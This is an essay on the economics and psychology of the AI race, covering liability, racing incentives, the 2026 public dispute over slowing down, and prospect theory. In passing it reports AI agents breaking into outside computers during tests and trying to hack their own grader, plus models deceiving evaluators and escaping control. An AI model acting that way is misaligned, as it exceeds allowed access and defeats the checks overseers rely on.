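Legal liability could make whoever causes a catastrophe pay for some of the damage. Suppose that by racing, a company leaves the total risk unchanged but makes it 2 percentage points more likely that its own system, instead of a rival's, causes the disaster. If the company suffers equally either way, it has no reason to care whose system is at fault. But if the law makes whoever causes a disaster pay 5,000, racing adds an expected charge of 2% of 5,000, or 100, which wipes out the 100 that racing was worth. Tan calculates that in a two-player race, the player at fault would have to owe twice the damage each player suffers for its incentives to match those of a planner who cared about both.

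Insurance would turn the same risk into a regular bill. To break even on a 2% yearly chance of a loss of 5,000, an insurer would have to charge at least 100 a year, or 50 if better testing halved the risk. A chief executive who has trouble imagining a catastrophe would easily understand the premium. But insurers usually set premiums using records of past losses, and there are none for AI catastrophes.

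Liability also fails if nobody can collect the money. A company can't pay more than it owns, and no court would exist after human extinction. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money with an independent party in advance. They would forfeit it if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. In Tan's equations, however, the penalty applies only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which understates what the proposal could do. To offset a gain of 100, a penalty that applies 2% of the time has to be 5,000, while one that applies every time only has to be 100.

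Tan concedes that no company or state could afford a deposit of twice the damage from a global catastrophe, and that a leader might think a smaller one worth losing to dominate the world. Somebody must also have the power to demand the deposit. A government can demand it from companies, but the American and Chinese governments would have to agree with each other to make deposits of their own.

Sharing the prize would weaken the motive to race. If the winner kept 60% of the 1,000 and the loser received 40%, winning would be worth only 200 more than losing, and racing would be worth 20 instead of 100. A leader who could remove 0.5 percentage points of risk by holding back, a benefit worth 50, would then do so.

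### Would leaders risk their own lives?

The main objection to this account is that an AI catastrophe might kill the leaders too. They could not escape human extinction the way a factory owner can escape his own smoke by moving upwind.

Leaders have taken this kind of danger seriously before. Polborn recounts that physicists working on the atomic bomb feared an explosion might ignite the oceans or the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American project, at first thought it better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run that risk. He later decided to go ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth was below about three in a million. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, reported that Hitler also disliked the possibility, and Polborn counts this among the reasons Hitler did not pursue a bomb. Compton and Hitler could each avoid the danger by not building a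 bomb, at least as long as the other side didn't build one either.

The risk of her own death gives a leader a reason to hold back only to the extent that holding back lowers that risk. If Δp is zero, the risk is the same whether she races or not. If Δp is above zero, self-interest does give her a reason not to race, but that reason leaves out the danger to about eight billion other people.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person. At that rate, avoiding a 2% risk would be worth $200,000 to the leader and $1,600 trillion to humanity. A founder who would make $10 billion by winning, and who could raise her chance of winning by 10 percentage points by racing, would have an expected gain of $1 billion from racing. A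 2% risk of death would stop her only if she valued her own life at more than $50 billion. Very rich people probably value their lives at more than $10 million, and most would count their children's lives too, but the total could still fall short of $50 billion.

This reply is less convincing for a president who hopes to gain only a somewhat better chance of re-election. Few people would accept an extra 2% chance of dying along with their families for that. If she raced anyway, she would probably not really believe the 2% figure, believe it without feeling the danger, or expect losing the race to be terrible too.

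## The view that the danger is overstated or that losing the race is worse

A leader who races may be weighing the risk of catastrophe correctly. She may think catastrophe so unlikely that Δp, the risk her restraint would remove, is close to zero. Or she may expect defeat by a rival to be a disaster too, which makes V, the difference between winning and losing, far larger than the profit or prestige of being ahead. Politicians often make both arguments at once, but either can be true without the other. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, for example, argues that controlling AI will require technical breakthroughs, and concludes that this makes it more important for the United States and its allies to direct the technology.

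### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for worrying less about catastrophe in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, with people still in control of it. In a well-known story, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such a system would have failed at something smaller long before anyone gave it that much power. If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible stole them instead, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

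An AI might also behave well in tests and misbehave once it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but consider it an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to catch it lying. Financial controls and well-defended computer networks would limit the damage if developers missed something.

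Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of catastrophe a speculative risk, meaning further research could show that the true risk is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Its path already determined whether it would hit, so more measurements were able to settle the question. The chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because it depends on events that nobody can observe in advance.

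A speculative risk still deserves weight while it is unresolved. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the danger from AI is real, and that if it is, a leader's restraint would lower the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Her Δp is then 2%, as in the earlier worked example, and restraint is worth 200 against a race gain of 100. Holding back without knowing whether the danger is real therefore leaves her 100 better off on average than racing. If she could find out first, and hold back only if the danger was real, she would be 190 better off on average than racing. So she has good reason to wait for an answer if it will come soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to treating speculative risks as a separate category and giving them low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to pay for research that would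 reduce the uncertainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no sound basis for a probability, and they don't offer a low one of their own. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but they say AI forecasters have nothing comparable. The forecasts often differ by orders of magnitude. No one knows how many benefits a restriction would block either, or even whether it would make a catastrophe less likely. If they are right, a leader can't estimate either side of the benchmark. They recommend policies that help whether or not superintelligence is coming, such as requiring companies to report accidents and protecting whistleblowers.

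Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments will compete by neglecting safety. They compare ordinary uses of AI with nuclear power, where an accident mostly harms the country that allowed it. There was an arms race in nuclear weapons but none in nuclear power. Carelessness can also hurt companies. Cruise, a self-driving car company, lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo. But social media companies have faced much less pressure to be careful, because it is hard to trace social harm to a particular product. The comparison with nuclear power does not cover military AI, which the essay excludes. It would also fail for a superintelligence that escaped control, which would not stay in one country.

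In May 2026, the two researchers returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agreed that criminals and terrorists could misuse AI without waiting for the economy to adopt it. They still opposed broad restrictions on AI models, because rival states can match the most advanced ones within months. They preferred defences such as finding weaknesses in hospital computers and screening orders for synthetic DNA. If they are right, a leader's Δp can be small even when the danger is large. However, they accepted that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and a few months might be enough to repair a power grid's software.

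### Huang and Sacks

The argument became a public dispute in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had recently broken into outside computers during tests, and two Anthropic researchers had left with warnings about safety.

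Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which designs the chips that run many AI models, complained that predictions of disaster were "not grounded in science" (Raj, 2026, *I'm telling you, it's a hoax*). He said AI companies could slow down voluntarily if they felt they were out of control. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks*, he called one of the departing researchers courageous but said the panic had created a false choice between speed and safety.

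Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's chief adviser on AI, in May 2025 calling loss of control a legitimate worry, but one that people were exaggerating far beyond the evidence. On 13 September 2026 he told Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. His post, which appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), also says "I don’t see what you see in the lab", leaving them to judge the danger even though he distrusted their warnings.

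Sacks argued that the companies had a selfish reason to be careful, since they could face enormous legal claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack. That incentive may work for an attack whose costs a company could pay and survive, though not for damage far beyond its means.

### Whom the warnings serve

Sacks and others accuse the leading companies of using fear to protect themselves from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major American airline. An audit costs about the same for a large company as for a small one, so compulsory audits hurt a start-up more. Legal liability grows with the harm a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more, but the article points out that Amodei's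 essay does not mention product liability.

Trump made nearly the opposite complaint. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. Sacks believes the rules would protect Anthropic and OpenAI, which would explain why the companies asked for them. But if the rules would ruin the companies, a desire to get rich can't be the reason they asked.

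Amodei answers the suspicion by saying that the evidence has changed. Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports that Amodei saw little point in slowing down in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. By 2026 he thought they could soon do far more, and that an extra year or two before they reached a critical level could substantially reduce the risk. Garekar reports that Amodei also answered Sacks's point about acting alone, saying that one company's voluntary restraint would not be enough. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, so a joint slowdown could require government help even if everyone's motives are good.

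The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* reports that OpenAI had already paused its largest planned training run of one kind after its own security incidents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, noted that his company had delayed an AI agent over safety concerns without asking its rivals to do the same. These delays are better evidence of sincerity than essays, because they slowed the companies down. But they also protected the companies from lawsuits and embarrassment, as Sacks would point out.

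ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. This could mean that Amodei's warning was insincere, or that he was caught in the kind of race he had described. Jack Clark, another leader of Anthropic, took the second view in *Import AI 458* (2026), writing that slowing down would probably be good but that development would continue at breakneck speed without a coordinated global slowdown.

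A bad motive would not make the warning false. Huang has a financial interest too. Nvidia has profited more than any other company from the boom in AI construction, and its shares fell 3.4% on the day he spoke, as investors worried that a slowdown would reduce spending. Both sides stand to gain from being believed, so their interests are weak evidence of who is right.

### Is the low estimate reasoned or convenient?

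Narayanan and Kapoor doubt comforting predictions about AI as much as frightening ones. They distrust forecasts of catastrophe, but they also say that nobody can reliably measure the benefits that restrictions would prevent. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 predicted the next few years of technical progress with remarkable accuracy but got most of the social effects wrong. They conclude that institutions should prepare to adapt instead of relying on anyone's predictions.

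Trump applies a less even standard to AI's dangers and gains. In a call to Huang on 14 September, which Huang put on speakerphone for an audience, Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. He also described AI as the oil of the next 20 or 25 years and as bigger than the internet. There is no record of similar events from which to estimate either the danger or the gains. If uncertainty is a reason to give the catastrophe little weight, it should also lower his estimate of the gains.

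The two predictions can still be consistent, since AI might make a country rich without becoming hard to control, as oil did. It is harder to believe that AI will be powerful enough to let one country dominate every other but could never threaten the country that built it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly and stay under human control, both a catastrophe and a decisive strategic advantage become less likely. A leader who relies on their argument to lower her estimate of Δp should therefore lower her estimate of V too.

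Narayanan and Kapoor expect developers to discover dangerous behaviour before a system has much power, but the incidents of 2026 give sceptics some reason to doubt this. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, recounts how a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. The developers discovered this during testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But testing is a weaker safeguard if a system can do harm during the test, and these agents had already reached outside computers.

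None of this shows that Trump's low estimate is merely convenient. He told Huang that "we have to be a little bit careful", and his view was not obviously popular. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* cites one poll in which 23% of people approved of his handling of AI and 57% disapproved, and another in which 79% of Republicans wanted a government agency to regulate AI. He may believe what he says, or he may care more about investment and rivalry with China than about what those voters think.

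### Racing as protection

The other argument for racing is that AI may be dangerous, but a rival's victory would be dangerous too. Asked in Ireland on 13 September whether the industry should slow down, Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also argued that winning would help to deal with the risks. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some safety measures but said that losing the American lead would threaten national security. The New Indian Express quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

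Suppose the leader in the earlier worked example decides that defeat would do another 5,000 of damage, because a hostile state could dictate her country's laws or disable its defences. V rises from 1,000 to 6,000, so racing is worth 600 instead of 100. Restraint is still worth only 200, so she races, even though she hasn't underweighted catastrophe. She would hold back only if that cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 6 percentage points.

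However, a leader needs more than fear of China to justify a larger estimate of the race gain. She has to estimate how much harm a rival's victory would do and how likely her own restraint is to cause it. A country that finishes six months behind might buy or copy the winner's technology, or it might fall under the winner's control permanently. Bessent assumes the second outcome in his remark. Anyone who gives full weight to a vague, unprecedented disaster involving China should be ready to do the same for one involving an AI escaping control.

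Talking this way can also make an agreement harder to reach. In the two-state model by Roussel and colleagues, raising the value of winning shrinks the range of cases in which both states would agree to pause. The model has four main outcomes: both states are happy to pause; both race; each prefers a joint pause but fears the other will cheat; or the stronger state wants to pause while the weaker one sees a chance to catch up. The New Indian Express places Amodei's proposal in the last group, since he wants America to slow down and also to widen its lead by restricting China's access to chips. In the model, the weaker state stops racing once it sees a catastrophe as worse than it had thought. That suggests sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing as well as withholding chips from it.

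China was calling the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the title of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published two days after Amodei's essay. This objection is about American motives, and Chinese officials could make it whether they thought the danger from AI was large or small. They have an obvious reason for suspicion because the call to slow down comes with chip restrictions. Sacks thought China very unlikely to join a global agreement.

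### Does winning make the winner safe?

A country that wins the race still has to control the system it has built. Racing can make the world safer, but only if the winner, despite hurrying, is still more careful than its rival would have been.

Suppose that if America holds back, it and China are equally likely to win, and that an American system would have a 5% chance of escaping control and a Chinese one 15%. The overall risk is then 10%. Now suppose that racing raises America's chance of winning to 60%. The table shows the overall risk in that case, depending on how much the hurry makes an American system less safe.

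| What America does | Chance America wins | Risk from an American system | Risk from a Chinese system | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 50% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Races with no loss of safety | 60% | 5% | 15% | 9% |
| Races and cuts testing | 60% | 10% | 15% | 12% |

These figures are invented, but they show that a little carelessness can undo the benefit of racing. Racing makes the world safer only if it leaves the risk from the American system below about 6.7%. Even a perfectly safe American system would leave a 6% overall risk, because China would still win 40% of the time. If American pressure made China hurry, the risk from the Chinese system would rise too.

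A long lead would also give a leader time to stop and test, but that time protects against catastrophe only if she uses it to pause. A leader who answers every warning by pointing to the nearest rival never pauses. She would need to say in advance how large a lead is enough.

RAND describes competition over AI as five races, one of which is to manage large-scale risks. A country could build the most capable system and still lose much of its value to accidents and misuse. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have used talk of an arms race to abandon the strict safety limits that made American military systems dependable. A military gains little from having a more powerful system than its enemy if commanders can't trust it to execute orders.

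The US government has some power to stop American companies. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks over a cybersecurity concern. That power helps only if officials recognise the danger in time and the AI system still obeys the company running it.

### The bomb and the atmosphere

American physicists faced both arguments in 1942, when they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. J. Robert Oppenheimer's team had found that the heat of an atomic explosion might set off nuclear fusion in the ocean or the atmosphere, and Oppenheimer passed this fear on to Arthur Compton. The physicists then calculated the danger, and the project continued. In an account by the historian Richard Rhodes that Polborn quotes, the calculated risk was slightly below Compton's limit of about three in a million.

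If the bomb raised the chance of winning the war by 10 percentage points, Compton's limit of three in a million implies that he considered the end of the world about 33,000 times as bad as losing. He clearly did not ignore the risk of catastrophe just because a dangerous rival was in the race. But with a limit that low, the whole decision depended on whether the calculation was right.

Polborn calls the precise figure "pure fantasy". A bomb either would or would not ignite the atmosphere, and the uncertainty was about whether the physicists had used the right model. Hans Bethe was sure there was no danger, but others were less certain. On the way to the first test, Enrico Fermi joked that ignition would take a miracle and put the chance of a miracle at 10%. Bomb designers later made serious mistakes. One early hydrogen bomb was two and a half times as powerful as calculated because they had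 wrongly assumed that a form of lithium in the fuel would be nearly inert. Polborn suggests that the danger might realistically have been 1%, more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

The physicists were right, and much larger explosions have since left the atmosphere intact. But their success is weak evidence about the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, because they were asking about one reaction in known materials and could answer using established physics. AI developers have no comparable equations for how a system more capable than themselves would behave. The case is better evidence that leaders in a race can stop to consider the risk of extinction than that they will assess it reliably.

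It also shows how a leader can misjudge what restraint would achieve. Germany never came close to building a bomb, so an American decision to stop would have removed nearly all of the danger of igniting the atmosphere at the time. If Germany had been about to test one, the danger would have remained even if the Americans had stopped. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans, still at war with Japan, tested their bomb two months later.

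## Whether people give small chances of disaster too little weight or too much

A leader who accepts that restraint would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points must still decide how much that reduction should matter. If people feel rare disasters too weakly, she will treat it as smaller than 2 points. Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of choice under risk, taken on its own, predicts that she will usually treat it as larger.

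### Chances that people read about

Standard decision theory recommends multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. In *Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) propose that people instead multiply the value by a decision weight, which tends to be higher than the probability when the probability is low and lower otherwise. This pattern, called probability weighting, may help explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets, since both appeal more to someone who gives unlikely events extra weight.

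Tversky and Kahneman (1992) later gave a formula for the weights in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. For a gamble that ends either in one particular loss or in no loss at all, it is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is the weight people give it. When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. When γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little.

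Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ from the choices of 25 graduate students, who each spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. A computer narrowed down the sure amounts until it found one the student considered as good or as bad as the gamble. The typical student thought a 1% chance of losing $400 was about as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the gamble costs only $4 on average. The median γ was 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains.

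With the figure for losses, a stated 1% chance counts as about 4% and a 10% chance as about 17%, but a 50% chance counts as only about 45%. So if a president reads that an AI programme carries a 1% chance of catastrophe, the theory by itself predicts that she will give the danger about four times the weight it deserves.

The estimate is least reliable for very small chances, which matter most here. Tversky and Kahneman claimed a good fit only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may either greatly overweight very small chances or ignore them. Their results varied even at 1%. The typical student thought a 1% chance of losing $200 was as bad as losing $3 for certain, which implies a weight of about 1.5%, not 4%.

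### Trimming a risk and removing it

One country's pause would rarely eliminate the risk of catastrophe, so the leader's decision depends on the difference between the weight she gives the risk if she races and the weight she gives the smaller risk if she holds back. The table applies the formula for losses to five cases in which restraint lowers the risk by exactly 2 percentage points.

| Chance of catastrophe if she races | Chance if she holds back | How large the reduction feels |
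|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 3% | 3.1 points |
| 10% | 8% | 2.1 points |
| 20% | 18% | 1.6 points |
| 50% | 48% | 1.2 points |

A leader who thinks the overall danger is small will therefore overvalue restraint, while one who thinks it is large will undervalue it. A leader who expects a 20% chance of disaster may be very worried about AI, but lowering the chance to 18% won't feel like much of an improvement to her.

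The top row is an example of the certainty effect, which is the extra value people place on a change that makes an outcome certain or rules it out. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it with 156 money managers, using imaginary bets on how the Dow Jones share index would move by the next day. In the first choice, 68% preferred a guaranteed $25,000 to a bet that paid $75,000 if the index rose by more than 35 points, nothing if it rose by between 30 and 35, and $25,000 otherwise. The second choice was the same, except that neither option paid anything if the index rose by less than 30 points or fell. This time 77% chose the chance of $75,000. Removing the same $25,000 from both options in the same circumstances is no reason to switch, but it meant that the safer option no longer guaranteed a payout.

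The certainty effect favours racing when a leader believes it would turn a probable win into a certain one. With the 1992 figure for gains, raising the chance of winning from 90% to 100% feels like a gain of about 29 points, whereas raising it from 50% to 60% feels like only about 5. In the earlier worked example, racing was worth 100 and restraint 200. If racing makes victory certain, it feels worth about 290. Restraint feels worth about 310 if it cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 3%, so the leader still narrowly chooses restraint. If it cuts the risk from 20% to 18%, it feels worth only about 160, so she races. These figures use only prospect theory's probability weights and leave out its other claims, such as that losses matter more to people than equal gains.

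The weights depend only on the probabilities, so making both stakes larger would not change them. In the 1992 study, the felt value of money also grew a little more slowly than the amount, at the same rate for gains and losses. If both stakes grew tenfold, each would feel about 7.6 times as large, and the leader's choice would stay the same. However, the largest sum in those gambles was $400.

### Chances that people learn from experience

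In the card experiment that Weber described, people who had read the odds chose very differently from people who had drawn practice cards. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) studied this difference in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. They presented 100 students in Haifa with pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The others saw two buttons on a screen and got an outcome each time they pressed one. They could press as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

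In one pair, students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had pressed the buttons. Across six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All six differences were in the direction expected if rare events influence people less when they learn from experience.

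Students typically pressed the buttons only about 15 times before choosing, so many saw the large loss less often than the odds implied, or never saw it. All 12 of these students took the gamble, while only six of the other 13 did. Later results also influenced students more than earlier ones. Results from the second half of a student's practice presses predicted 75% of the final choices, and results from the first half predicted 59%.

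Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) combined many such experiments in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*. Their data covered about 45,000 choices from experience and 31,000 from description. The gap between the two kinds of choice was smaller than in Haifa, at 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points depending on how they measured it. It was about 20 points when people chose between a safe option and a risky one, but only about 7.5 when both options were risky. The smaller figure is probably the better guide for a leader in an AI race, who usually faces two risky options because a rival may cause the catastrophe while she holds back.

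Some of this gap is not underweighting in the strict sense. When people could stop practising whenever they liked, they never saw at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. Someone who has never seen the large loss may simply have a low estimate of the risk. According to Barron and Ursino (2013) in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Craig Fox and Liat Hadar suggested in 2006 that such sampling error caused the gap.

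Rare events influence people less when they learn the odds from experience than when they read them. Wulff and colleagues found that this gap remained in 3,681 trials in which the outcomes people had seen closely matched the true odds. But the gap alone doesn't show that people underweight rare events after experience, because readers may be overweighting them. Attempts to measure the weights directly have disagreed. In the research that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, 12 analyses concluded that people underweight rare events after experience, while 14 concluded that they overweight them.

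### Which case an AI catastrophe resembles

Hertwig and colleagues use a childhood vaccine to show how two people with the same statistics can disagree. Parents can read that about one child in 14,000 will have a seizure after the injection. Doctors can read the same figure, but they have also vaccinated many children, and few doctors have seen a seizure follow. The parents may therefore worry more than the doctor. A head of government reading a report on AI risk is in a similar position to the parents, while the head of a laboratory that has released dozens of models is more like the doctor.

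Both leaders, even the head of the laboratory, know about an AI catastrophe only from descriptions, which on their own might lead them to give it too much weight. But experience can override odds that people have read. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between a sure loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. At first they tended to prefer the sure loss, as prospect theory predicts, but after fewer than five rounds of seeing the results, they preferred the gamble. A leader who takes a warning seriously before the first release may likewise stop worrying after a few releases without a catastrophe.

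Leaders also aren't given a single probability, as participants in these experiments were. One adviser might put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and another might say nobody can put a number on it. Prospect theory can predict how a leader will weigh 10%, but not whether she will accept the figure. Tversky and Kahneman mention evidence that people would often rather bet on a subject they know well, even when the odds are vague, than on a game of chance with clear odds. A chief executive who has spent years judging competitors may similarly be drawn to betting that she can beat them.

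### When a small chance counts as nothing

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) report in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* on a game in which players managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five natural hazards. Rarer hazards did proportionally more damage, so the average loss from each was $495, and insurance against any one of them cost $500.

| Chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Players who insured |
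|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $247,500 | 33% |
| 1% | $49,500 | 45% |
| 5% | $9,900 | 52% |
| 10% | $4,950 | 49% |
| 25% | $1,980 | 73% |

The largest loss would have taken a player's whole farm, yet two thirds of players left themselves exposed to it. Prospect theory's 1992 formulas predict the reverse, that players would be keenest to insure against the rarest loss and slightly unwilling to insure against the most common one.

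Slovic and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people can worry about only so many things, so they ignore dangers that seem almost impossible, such as a falling lift or an exploding television. The second is that people treat insurance as an investment and want a good chance of getting something back. A player who thought this way might have believed the rare loss could happen and still seen the premium as wasted money. The game therefore doesn't prove that two thirds of the players treated a 0.2% chance as zero, though some probably did.

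The results give reason to doubt that the size of an AI catastrophe will by itself make leaders careful. In the game, fewer players protected themselves as the loss grew larger and rarer. Slovic and colleagues concluded that frightening people with descriptions of car crashes would not persuade them to wear seat belts unless it also made a crash seem more likely. They cite a review by Kenneth Higbee, which suggested that a more terrible threat might seem less believable. People who accept that not brushing their teeth might give them cavities would not accept that it might make them go blind. An adviser who describes human extinction to get a leader's attention could also fail to be believed.

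### When fear takes over

People can also react strongly to a bad outcome while hardly considering how unlikely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect in 2002, and argued that it happens when the outcome arouses strong emotions. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical answer was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1%, and only $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was a loss of $20, the typical answers at those same chances were $1 and $18.

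The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer looked for similar behaviour after 11 September 2001, when terrorists hijacked and crashed four airliners. Many Americans drove instead of flying in the following months, although driving is more dangerous over the same distance. Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with those in earlier years. He estimated that about 350 more people died than expected, which is more than died aboard the four planes. Some people may have driven to avoid long airport queues rather than because they feared a hijacking.

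The travellers who switched out of fear had seen the hijackings on television, and most of them had driven safely thousands of times, so they could overreact to the danger of flying and hardly notice the danger of driving. Slovic and colleagues suggested something similar about nuclear power in the 1970s. The public had no first-hand experience of its safety and relied on the news, which covered breakdowns more than normal operation. AI differs because many people who read about its dangers also use it every day without harm.

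Probability neglect could make leaders too cautious about AI if they imagine a catastrophe vividly enough, but it could also make them race. An official who can easily picture living under a hostile superpower may react to that fear without asking how likely the outcome is, or how much a few months' delay would add to the danger. The shock experiment suggests that telling him the chance is 1% might do little to calm him.

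### One trip or a lifetime

Slovic and colleagues thought so few American drivers wore seat belts because people considered the risk of a single trip rather than a lifetime of driving. They estimated that about one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and about one in 100,000 caused a disabling injury. Nearly every trip without a belt therefore ended safely, which reinforced the decision not to wear one. But over 50 years and 40,000 trips, the same figures imply about a 1% chance of dying and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

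They tested the idea on 79 people, mostly students, who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. One group read the risks for a single trip, and the other read the risks for a lifetime of driving. Only four of the 41 people in the single-trip group (about 10%) thought the information would change how much they used seat belts. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to use them more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

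The comparison was confounded because the two groups also read different arguments. The single-trip group read that seat belts were unnecessary because the risk was so small, while the lifetime group read that they were important because the risk was so high. Some participants may have just accepted the argument they were given. The study also measured only what people said they would do, and the researchers doubted that intentions to wear seat belts would last through thousands more safe trips.

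Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with prospect theory's formula. If the formula held for such tiny chances, a driver would treat a fatal risk of one in 3.5 million as though it were about one in 33,000. Splitting a lifetime's risk into single trips should therefore make people worry more in total. Instead, it seems to have made them worry less, probably because the risk of each trip was too small to worry them.

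AI developers split up risk similarly when they approve one model at a time. If a company plans 20 releases, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 2%. A board might give that 2% its full weight or more if it reviewed the whole plan, but if it reviewed each release separately, it might dismiss the 0.1% every time and so accept the total risk without considering it.

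### When to expect each error

Leaders are most likely to give a small chance of disaster too much weight when they read a specific figure of a few per cent, face a single decision, and believe that restraint would remove the danger completely. For example, prospect theory predicts that a president deciding whether to sign a treaty would value it about three times too highly if she thought it would cut the risk from 2% to zero. Fear could add to the error, especially soon after a vivid disaster.

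A chief executive approving his company's twentieth release is more likely to give a small chance of disaster too little weight. His staff put the risk at 0.1%, and the last 19 releases went well, so it is easy for him to treat the danger as zero. If he instead believes that AI already has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, he may still undervalue a delay that would lower it to 18%.

Advisers can influence which mistake a leader makes by choosing the period their figures cover. A chief executive who dismisses a 0.1% chance of disaster from the next release may pay attention to a 2% chance from the next 20. Some people would then give the 2% too much weight, as the students did with many of their small gambles. But the longer period at least makes him consider a risk he would otherwise take without noticing.

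## How politicians weigh risk and delay

Most experiments on risk use students or members of the public. Politicians may choose better, since weighing risks is part of their job, or worse, if politics attracts people who like to gamble. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared how members of parliament and ordinary citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel responded to several decision problems.

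### Lives saved and lives lost

In 2014, 154 legislators answered a version of a well-known problem about a disease. In the original, the disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Some participants choose between a safe programme that will certainly save 200 people and a gamble with a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. Others read the same options described as deaths, so that 400 people will certainly die under the safe programme, while the gamble has a one in three chance that nobody dies and a two in three chance that all 600 do. Under either description, both options leave 400 people dead on average.

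Describing the outcomes in terms of deaths made legislators about twice as likely to gamble. This description is a loss frame because it presents the outcomes as losses from a reference point, here everyone staying alive.

| Group | Chose the gamble when reading about lives saved | Chose the gamble when reading about lives lost |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | 41% | 80% |
| Citizens | 36% | 71% |

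The wording shifted legislators' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35, so political experience did not visibly reduce its effect. The shift was 42 points among Belgian legislators and 45 among Canadian legislators. It was only 16 points among Israeli legislators, but just 29 of them took part, too few to rule out chance. Some legislators read a version meant to make them feel more accountable for the decision, which also made no clear difference, as 54% of them gambled, compared with 60% of the others.

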